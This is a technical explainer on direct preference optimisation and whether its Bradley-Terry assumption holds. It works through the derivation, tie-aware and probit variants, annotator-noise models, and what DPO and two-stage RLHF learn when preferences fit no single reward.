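# Bradley-Terry model misspecification in direct preference optimisation

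## Preference data, reward models and direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one". *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score answers and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO does not need the scoring model. Its loss is calculated from the probabilities that the language model gives to the two answers, so developers can minimise it with ordinary supervised training.

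The DPO shortcut assumes that people choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry model. In this model, each answer has a single number, its reward, and the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards, through a fixed S-shaped curve. If real choices do not follow this model, we need to ask both whether DPO still produces the same language model as RLHF and whether either method produces one that people want. These questions are separate because both methods could make the same mistake and produce the same unwanted language model.

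DPO is now used mostly in open model development. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, used it on both sizes of a family of fully open Swiss models, and *Jais 2* (2026) reports its use on more than 200,000 preference pairs for a family of Arabic-centric models. It is much less common at the frontier, where most laboratories, in Lambert's view (*Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF), have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance.

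### Comparison records

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). The record shows which response was preferred but not how strongly, so any information about the strength of a preference has to come from how often similar responses win across many records.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, for example, how OpenAI collected such records for its InstructGPT project. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, showed them between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and asked them to rank the responses. It then split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 comparisons from four responses and 36 from nine. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

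We cannot tell from that agreement figure alone whether annotators disagree because they make mistakes or because their tastes differ. Suppose all annotators share the same taste, but each picks the better response in a pair with probability 0.84. Two of them will then agree about 73% of the time. The rate is the same if every annotator is perfectly consistent, but 84% favour one response in each pair and 16% favour the other.

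Data collection can also remove awkward cases before training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare one- or two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. People could mark two clips as equally good or say they could not compare them, and the researchers left the incomparable pairs out of the dataset.

Lambert notes that most modern DPO data are labelled by a strong language model rather than a person. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues generated responses with a pool of 24 models and had another model score each response from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. They averaged the four scores, then took the top response to each prompt as preferred and the bottom one as rejected. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open model family, argues that the quality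 gap between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. The Olmo 3 developers therefore built 125,000 pairs by taking the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). On data like these, the Bradley-Terry model describes the rule that produced the labels rather than human choice.

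### The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models

Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}},$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Equivalently, the reward gap equals the preference log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the annotator prefers $y_1$ divided by the probability that the annotator does not. Only gaps matter: adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives an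 estimate of who will win.

The model is more restrictive than the formula suggests, because gaps add up. If annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.73, and B to C with probability 0.73, each gap is about 1. The gap between A and C is then about 2, so under the model they must prefer A to C with probability 0.88. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, describes the restriction by counting free parameters. With $t$ items the model has $t-1$, while an unrestricted description needs a separate probability for each of the $t(t-1)/2$ pairs. For ten responses, the model has 9 free parameters and the unrestricted description has 45.

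The model is also useful because it gives each item a single worth, which lets it predict comparisons that nobody made. Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons, in which nobody compared the third version with the fourth. Their fitted worths are 0.229 and 0.143, so the model predicts that tasters would choose the third version over the fourth about 62% of the time. A developer who scores a new response with a reward model relies on the same kind of inference, because nobody has compared that response with any other.

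The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. The annotator picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time with probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. The probability of the ranking $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K$ is therefore

$$p(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

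If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the Plackett-Luce model ranks the best one first with probability 0.67, and then ranks the second best above the last with probability 0.73. The probability of ranking all three in order of reward is the product of these, 0.49. With two responses, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Both models are much older than language models. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the pairwise formula to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley's interest came from sensory testing, where tasters tire quickly and judge best with few samples at a time. In one of their first examples, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first judge chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons and the second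 chose it in 7 of 10, so pooling their answers hid their disagreement. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula from an axiom of choice, under which the relative odds of picking one item over another do not depend on what other items are available. Robin Plackett published his paper on rankings in 1975.

### Two-stage RLHF

A policy is a language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Two-stage RLHF usually starts with a policy already fine-tuned on example answers. A frozen copy of this policy serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

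In the first stage, developers fit a reward model to the comparison records by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Training a reward model with the pairwise loss is maximum-likelihood estimation of the Bradley-Terry model, with a neural network in place of a table of scores. The loss on a record is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response 1 higher than the other response, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower. The InstructGPT team built its reward model from a fine-tuned language model with 6 billion parameters, replacing the final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. The team's contractors supplied full rankings, but it applied the pairwise loss to every pair from a ranking instead of using the Plackett-Luce formula.

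Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing the worse option approaches zero as the reward gap grows, but people still make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that 10% of responses were random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. The later InstructGPT and standard DPO losses do not include this correction.

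The second stage leaves the reward model fixed and looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy generates. The second is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they diverge, and the coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Since the policy has to generate responses before the reward model can score them, developers optimise this objective by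 reinforcement learning, typically with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This requires keeping several large models in memory and sampling constantly during training.

### The DPO loss and the claim of equivalence

DPO replaces both stages with one loss on the same records:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x,y_w) - \hat r_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

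where $\hat r_\pi = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is called the implicit reward. The direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss is therefore the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of the reward. The implicit reward is positive if training has made a response more probable than it was under the reference policy, and negative if training has made it less probable.

The scale of the implicit reward depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, an implicit reward gap of 1 requires the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's to rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Small changes to each token's probability can produce this large factor, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time). If both responses are 200 tokens long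 and each accounts for half of the change in the log ratio, the average shift is about 2.5% per token.

Rafailov and colleagues claimed that DPO implicitly optimises the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms, the KL-penalised reward above. Their supporting theorem is that, under mild assumptions, any reward function consistent with a Plackett-Luce or Bradley-Terry model equals the implicit reward of some policy, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels from every comparison. On this account, DPO can skip the reward model without restricting which of these reward functions it can represent.

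The theorem concerns which rewards and policies the two methods can represent and where their optima lie. It does not imply that two actual training runs will match, and in the paper's experiments they did not. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge and the same sampling temperature, DPO's output beat human-written references about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. The theorem also does not establish that annotators have a reward function. The paper assumes that some latent reward generates their preferences.

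### Misspecification

A statistical model is misspecified when no member of the assumed family matches the distribution that produced the data. For example, suppose annotators prefer response A to B with probability 0.73, B to C with probability 0.73, and A to C with probability 0.60. These preferences rank A first, B second and C third, with no cycle. Yet no three rewards can reproduce them under the Bradley-Terry model, because the first two probabilities imply that the third is 0.88. Even with unlimited data and an unlimited network, a developer would get at least one of the three probabilities wrong.

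Two other sources of error can look like a failure of the Bradley-Terry assumption. The first is a network with too little capacity. Annotators might follow Bradley-Terry exactly, with rewards that depend on whether a proof is correct, while the network cannot distinguish a correct proof from a flawed one. Strictly speaking, this is also misspecification, because the network cannot express the true rewards, but a larger network can fix it, while no network can fix the A, B, C example. The second is too little data. The network can express the right rewards, but the estimate misses them by chance or because the records do not cover the relevant responses. More records of the right kind bring the estimate closer.

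Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, make a related distinction between the error of turning pairwise preferences into single scores and the error of a reward model that must generalise from finite data. They hold that DPO keeps the first error and removes the second. They are right about the first, but the claim about the second seems too generous, because DPO's implicit reward is also learned from finite data and must also generalise to responses outside it.

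For small problems, the fit of the Bradley-Terry model can be checked directly. Bradley compares the fitted model with an unrestricted one that has a free probability for every pair, and finds no reason to doubt the fit for a taste test of four products. This check needs many judgements of the same pair, and the taste test had at least 54 for each pair compared. A language-model dataset usually has only one label per pair, and with such data one cannot tell from a high training loss whether the preference model, the network or the sample is at fault.

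## What each assumption contributes to the derivation

The DPO derivation starts from a reward and ends with a loss on comparison records. The first half relates rewards to policies and holds regardless of what annotators prefer. Only the second half uses the Bradley-Terry model, and a weaker assumption could serve much of the same purpose there.

### Step 1: the optimal policy for a given reward

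Take one prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$. The second stage of RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a search for the policy that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right].$$

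Rafailov and colleagues then define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of $\pi^*$ sum to one. The quantity to minimise then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero if $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

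Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and $\beta = 1$. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward gives 1.359, 0.300 and 0.074, which add up to $Z = 1.733$. Dividing by $Z$ gives the optimal policy, (0.784, 0.173, 0.042). Its average reward is 0.742 and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.192, so it scores 0.550 on the objective. A policy that always answers A has a reward of 1 and a KL penalty of 0.693, so it scores 0.307, barely more than the reference policy's 0.3.

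This step assumes that $\pi$ can be any distribution over responses, which is an idealisation, since a real network can represent only some of them. It assumes nothing about comparisons or annotators, so the reward could be, for example, the number of unit tests that a program passes.

### Step 2: from the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

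In the example, the log ratios are 0.450, −0.550 and −1.550, and $\log Z$ is 0.550. Adding $\log Z$ to each log ratio recovers the rewards 1, 0 and −1.

The derivation has still not used a preference model. $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute exactly because it sums over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{940}$ responses of 200 tokens. Sampling can estimate $Z(x)$, but Rafailov and colleagues consider that it takes too much computation to be useful.

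### Step 3: cancelling the partition function

Now suppose that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on their rewards only through the difference. By step 2, each reward equals the implicit reward of $\pi^*$ plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the difference is

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y_1) - \hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y_2).$$

The partition function cancels because it is the same for both responses. In the example, the log ratios of A and B differ by 1, as do those of B and C, and these differences equal the reward gaps.

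DPO can do without a reward model because $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels from the preference probabilities. This term shifts every reward for a prompt by the same amount, so the cancellation only requires that such shifts leave preference probabilities unchanged, which is a much weaker assumption than Bradley-Terry.

Both responses must also answer the same prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue for comparing responses to different prompts as well. A reward model can train on such pairs, but the DPO loss cannot use them as it stands, because the two prompts have different partition functions, whose logarithms would not cancel.

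### Step 4: the logistic link

At this point the preference probability could be any increasing function $F$ of the implicit reward gap. The Bradley-Terry model takes $F$, which statisticians call the link, to be the logistic function $\sigma$. Fitting the policy by maximum likelihood then minimises the DPO loss, which is the average of $-\log \sigma(\text{gap})$, where the gap is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's.

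The link determines how much each record affects the policy update. A training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, scaled by $\beta$ and a weight of $\sigma(-\text{gap})$. Training starts from the reference policy, so every implicit reward is initially zero and every record has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 when the gap reaches 2, and rises to 0.88 when the gap is -2, where the rejected response has the higher implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

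The logistic link also fixes the unit of reward. It has no parameter for how noisy annotators are, so the noise ends up in $\beta$. According to *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), if the annotators' noise has scale $s$ and the KL penalty has coefficient $\lambda$, the $\beta$ in the DPO loss equals $\lambda / s$. Suppose two groups of annotators share the same rewards, with a gap of 1 between two responses, but have noise scales of 0.5 and 2. The first group will prefer the better response 88% of the time, and the second 62%. If a developer sets $\beta = 1$ for both, DPO learns gaps of 2 and 0.5, so the policy trained on the noisier group stays closer to the reference policy. The same happens in two-stage RLHF, where the reward model learns rewards in the same units.

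### Step 5: reading the minimiser as the optimum

One can minimise the DPO loss on any comparison records, but calling the result the optimal policy for the annotators' reward requires assuming that they have a reward and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats DPO as a classifier whose input is a prompt with two responses and whose label records which response won. A classifier that could output any number for any pair would minimise the loss by learning the preference log-odds of each pair. But DPO's output is always a difference between two implicit rewards, so its outputs for A against B, B against C and C against A must sum to zero.

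If the preference log-odds are reward differences, the constraint introduces no error. Given enough records on enough pairs and a flexible enough network, the implicit reward gaps converge to the true ones and the policy converges to $\pi^*$. If the log-odds are not reward differences, there is no true reward, and the $\pi^*$ in the derivation is undefined. DPO still returns a policy, but by step 2 every policy that gives each response a positive probability is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the returned policy's optimality in this sense is no reassurance.

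Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation also makes an unstated assumption that the optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This assumption can fail. Suppose the reference policy gives the better of two responses a probability of 0.2 and the worse one 0.8, with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy is then (0.405, 0.595), which still favours the worse response. But the implicit reward gap is $\log(0.405/0.2) - \log(0.595/0.8) = 1$, which matches the true gap and gives the correct Bradley-Terry probability of 0.73. So the algebra does not seem to need the extra assumption, and two-stage RLHF has the same optimum. Yang and colleagues are right, though, that a low DPO loss does not mean that the policy is more likely to generate the preferred response. Wills and colleagues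 also point out that the loss measures changes relative to the reference policy, and that both responses can lose probability while their ratio moves in the right direction.

### Reward equivalence classes and Theorem 1

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a term $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt. Their Lemma 1 shows that adding such a term does not change the predicted preferences under either Plackett-Luce or Bradley-Terry. Their Lemma 2 shows that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy, because the factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator and every term of $Z(x)$, and so cancels. For example, comparison data cannot distinguish rewards of 11, 10 and 9 for three responses to a prompt from rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but both sets lead to the same policy.

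Theorem 1 assumes that $\beta > 0$ and that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. Every class of equivalent rewards then contains one of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. The proof subtracts $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class. The new reward is still in the class because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt, and by step 2 the new reward has this form.

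Each class also contains only one such reward. If the implicit rewards of two policies differed by $f(x)$, one policy would equal the other multiplied by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Each policy's probabilities must sum to one, so $f(x)$ must be zero. In the running example, (1, 0, −1) and (11, 10, 9) both lead to the reward (0.450, −0.550, −1.550).

So a policy is as expressive a reward model as a network built to output scores, if both have unlimited capacity. But the theorem doesn't cover preferences that don't come from a reward. A policy over ten responses has nine free probabilities, because they must sum to one. That is enough for the nine parameters of a Bradley-Terry model, but not for 45 separate pairwise probabilities. A larger network doesn't help, because the policy still has only nine free probabilities.

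*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues) describes replacing pairwise preferences with pointwise rewards as an approximation. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves guarantees for preference learning even when Bradley-Terry is wrong, but acknowledges that its analysis shares DPO's assumption of a single scoring function and that no scalar reward can fully capture cyclic preferences.

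### Rankings

The same substitution works for the Plackett-Luce model. Write $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ for the implicit reward. In the Plackett-Luce formula, every exponential in the numerator and the denominator contains the same factor, $Z(x)^\beta$, which cancels. For records that rank $K$ responses from $y_1$ down to $y_K$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\hat r(x,y_j)}}\right].$$

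When there are three responses and the policy equals the reference policy, each of the six rankings has probability 1/6 and the loss is 1.79. In the running example, the optimal policy gives the ranking A, B, C a probability of 0.49, which lowers the loss on that ranking to 0.72.

If rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, each pair of responses within them follows Bradley-Terry. This is because, when the first of $y_1$ and $y_2$ appears in a ranking, the odds that it is $y_1$ are $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ to $e^{r(x,y_2)}$, whatever other responses remain.

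Pairwise preferences can fit a Bradley-Terry model even when the full rankings don't fit a Plackett-Luce model. Suppose half of the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50-50, so a Bradley-Terry model with equal rewards fits perfectly. A Plackett-Luce model with equal rewards predicts that B comes first a third of the time, but no annotator ranks it first. A developer who splits these rankings into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did, would see no sign of a problem. Plackett-Luce also assumes Luce's axiom of choice (also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives), which researchers cannot test by showing people only two responses at a time.

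### Changes that keep the derivation intact

The best-known alternative to the logistic link is the probit link, which uses the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ and dates from Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s. The partition function still cancels, and the loss becomes $-\log \Phi(\text{gap})$.

The logistic and probit links are hard to tell apart for probabilities in the middle of the range. If annotators prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.73 each, the logistic link implies 0.88 for A over C and the probit link implies 0.89. Detecting that difference would take several thousand judgements of that one pair. Hamilton and colleagues likewise report that the fitted models are usually very similar.

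The links differ more on pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* notes that the logistic loss grows linearly with the size of the error and the probit loss quadratically. For a pair wrong by 10, the logistic loss is 10, while a probit loss rescaled to match the logistic curve near the middle is about 20. For a pair wrong by 20, the losses are 20 and about 72. A probit version of DPO would therefore be more sensitive to mislabelled pairs.

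*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result from axioms that are weaker than those of Bradley-Terry and allow annotators to decline to choose. Under these axioms, the preference probability is a strictly increasing function $F$ of a difference in utility, with $F(z) + F(-z) \le 1$. Any shortfall from 1 is the probability of declining. The partition function still cancels. The paper also proves that any strictly increasing training loss can be combined with any choice model in this family.

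I think the choice of link can still matter despite the last result, because the ordinary DPO loss always pulls the implicit reward gap towards the preference log-odds. If annotators follow a probit model with a reward gap of 1, they prefer the better response 84% of the time, and DPO learns a gap of 1.67. For a probit gap of 2, DPO would need to learn a gap of 3.76, more than twice 1.67, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 on the probit scale do not exactly fit any Bradley-Terry model.

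The KL penalty can be replaced too. Zhou and colleagues show that the cancellation also works for Bregman divergences, a family of penalties that includes KL, but the form of the implicit reward changes. With a squared-distance penalty, for example, the difference between the two policies' probabilities replaces the log ratio, as long as none of those probabilities is zero.

Ties need a model with three outcomes. The Bradley-Terry model has no room for them, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replace it with two extensions from 1967 and 1970. Let $d$ be the reward gap. In the Rao-Kupper model, an annotator cannot perceive small differences and declares a tie below some threshold $\alpha$, so the probability of preferring the first response is $\sigma(d - \alpha)$. In the Davidson model, the probability of a tie is proportional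 to the geometric mean of the two preference probabilities, and the probability of preferring the first response is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}},$$

where $\nu$ controls how common ties are. Both formulas depend on the rewards only through $d$, so the derivation goes through. The table gives the probabilities for a reward gap of 1, with the tie parameters that Chen and colleagues use, under which equally good responses tie half of the time.

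| Model | Prefers the better response | Tie | Prefers the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.73 | none | 0.27 |
| Probit | 0.84 | none | 0.16 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Davidson | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.14 |

Developers commonly discard ties before running DPO. Whether this distorts the learned rewards depends on which model of ties is correct. Under the Davidson model, the odds that the remaining judgements favour the better response are still $e^d$, where $d$ is the reward gap, so Bradley-Terry holds exactly and discarding ties only loses data. Under the Rao-Kupper model, when the true gap is 1, 81% of the remaining judgements favour the better response instead of 73%, and DPO would learn a gap of 1.47. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also finds that a model without ties gives biased estimates of preference strength.

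To test the tie-aware losses, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair. They also ran a summarisation experiment. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response marked as preferred, worsened results at nearly every distance from the reference policy. Adding them as labelled ties, with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson loss, matched the performance of DPO on clear pairs alone, at a smaller KL divergence from the reference policy.

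The tie-aware policies were also better at recognising ties. With $\beta = 0.1$, the Rao-Kupper version correctly classified 73% of unseen translation pairs as clear or tied, against 60% for ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs. Ordinary DPO recognised only a third of the ties, and tended to give tied pairs a preference probability near 0 or 1. These ties came from a metric or from a model's own margins, so the experiments do not show how well either formula describes people who cannot decide. *TODO* (2024), which uses another tie-aware extension of Bradley-Terry, reports consistently better results than DPO.

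### Changes that break it

The cancellation fails if annotators respond to the level of the rewards as well as the gap between them. Suppose annotators can also answer "neither is good enough", and this option competes with the two responses like a third response with a reward of 0. If the two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, annotators reject both 21% of the time. If the rewards are −1 and −2, they reject both 67% of the time, although the gap is the same. To fit these answers, DPO would need to know $Z(x)$. Zhou and colleagues' model does not cover this case, because it treats declining to choose as a sign that two responses are hard to compare.

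The derivation also fails if the developer wants to maximise another function of the reward. Bradley-Terry fits the same data equally well with worths, $w = e^r$, in place of rewards. But preferences depend on the ratio of two worths, so the partition function does not cancel for a policy that maximises average worth. In the running example, this policy would choose A with probability 0.87 instead of 0.78. A developer using two-stage RLHF can transform the reward model's output before the second stage, but standard DPO has the logarithmic scale built in.

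The most serious failure occurs when no reward can fit the preferences under any increasing link. This happens in the earlier example, where the probabilities are 0.73 for A over B, 0.73 for B over C and 0.60 for A over C. The first two probabilities require equal, positive reward gaps. The gap between A and C is their sum, so its probability has to be above 0.73. If the third probability were 0.85, Bradley-Terry would still be wrong, but another increasing link could fit all three.

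### When annotator noise gives the logistic link

A model of how annotators differ gives one justification for the logistic link. Sun and colleagues assume that each response has a fixed reward, to which an annotator adds a personal bias. The annotator always picks the response with the higher total, so all the randomness comes from which annotator sees the pair. If the biases are independent across responses and follow a Gumbel distribution with the same scale, the result is the Bradley-Terry model.

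The calculation is short. A standard Gumbel variable falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the two rewards. The second response's total falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{r_2 - t})$. Multiplying by the density of the first response's total and integrating gives

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{r_1 - t} \exp\big(-(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2})\, e^{-t}\big)\, dt = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}.$$

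With normally distributed biases, the same argument gives the probit link. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) lists several other distributions researchers have used, each with its own link. All of these models keep the cancellation if the noise does not depend on the rewards, because choices then depend only on reward differences, as *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) notes for this family.

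Hamilton and colleagues describe an argument from psychology that gives some reason to expect Gumbel noise. It treats an impression as built from many small stimuli. The impression is approximately normal if it is the average of those stimuli, but typically approaches a Gumbel distribution if it is their maximum. Roughly, then, the logistic link suits annotators who react to the most striking feature of a response, and the probit link suits those who weigh many features.

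The shape of the noise probably matters less than the assumption that biases are independent and equally large for every pair. Suppose some annotators like short answers. Their biases towards two short responses are nearly the same and mostly cancel, but they don't cancel when a short response is compared with a long one. Let short responses A and B have rewards of 1 and 0 and a long response C have a reward of −1, and suppose the noise is twice as large in comparisons involving C. Annotators will prefer A to B with probability 0.73, B to C with probability 0.62, and A to C with probability 0.73. Under a fixed link, the equal probabilities for A over B and A over C would mean that B and C are equally good, which contradicts the 0.62. So no fixed link can fit these preferences, even though a shared reward helped to produce them.

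The noise account is even less useful when a language model labels the data, as for Apertus 1.5. If the judge model gives the same scores, and therefore the same label, every time a comparison is repeated, there are no annotator biases to average over, and the logistic link is only a convenient choice of loss.

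## What both methods learn when the model is wrong

Even when no Bradley-Terry model fits the preference data, DPO and two-stage RLHF each produce a policy. The claim that the two methods are equivalent then has two readings. The weak one is that DPO returns the optimal policy for the reward learned by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the same data. The strong one is that this policy is also optimal for the reward that produced the data.

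The weak reading compares the two training methods with each other, while the strong reading compares their result with the annotators' preferences. Rafailov and colleagues had no need to separate them because they assumed that annotators follow a Bradley-Terry model. Under that assumption, both readings hold given enough data. Without it, the weak reading still holds under idealised conditions, but the strong reading fails.

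### Proof of the weak reading

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove the weak reading as Proposition 4, in an appendix. Take any reward function $r$ and let $\pi_r$ be its optimal policy, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. The implicit reward of $\pi_r$ differs from $r$ only by a term that depends on the prompt, so the two have the same gap for every pair of responses. Both losses are averages of $-\log \sigma(\text{gap})$ over the same records. Therefore

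$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_r) = \mathcal{L}_R(r).$$

This holds for every reward function, good or bad, and for any set of records.

Now let $\hat r$ minimise the reward-model loss, and suppose that some policy $\pi'$ had a lower DPO loss than $\pi_{\hat r}$. Since $\pi'$ is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, the equation above implies that this reward would have a lower reward-model loss than $\hat r$. This is impossible because $\hat r$ minimises that loss, so $\pi_{\hat r}$ also minimises the DPO loss. Conversely, if a policy minimises the DPO loss, its implicit reward minimises the reward-model loss by the same argument, and reinforcement learning on that reward leads back to the same policy.

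The proof uses the Bradley-Terry formula as part of the loss, but does not depend on how annotators choose. In the earlier example, annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.73, B to C with probability 0.73, and A to C with probability 0.60. If they compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards are 0.46, 0 and −0.46. With $\beta = 1$ and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two-stage RLHF gives the policy (0.651, 0.246, 0.103). DPO reaches the same policy, whose log ratios to the reference, 0.264, −0.199 and −0.662, have the same gaps as the fitted rewards. Both methods therefore predict that annotators prefer A to C with probability 0.72, although the true probability is 0.60.

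*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies a setting where each user follows a Bradley-Terry model with different utilities, so the pooled preferences generally don't fit any single Bradley-Terry model. It too treats the two methods as equivalent in this setting, so its results on how much average utility RLHF can lose also apply to DPO. More generally, switching from DPO to two-stage RLHF doesn't help a developer whose only concern is misspecification.

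The proof of Proposition 4 also works no matter how strongly the reference policy favours the rejected responses. The two optima therefore coincide even where both still favour a rejected response, which is the case where Yang and colleagues argue that the equivalence fails.

### Conditions of Proposition 4

The proposition assumes that the reward-model loss has a finite minimiser. If A beats B in every comparison and there are no other responses, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. Gölz and colleagues note that a finite solution exists, and is unique up to a shift, if every response wins at least one comparison against every other. It is also enough that, however the responses are divided into two groups, each group wins at least one comparison against the other.

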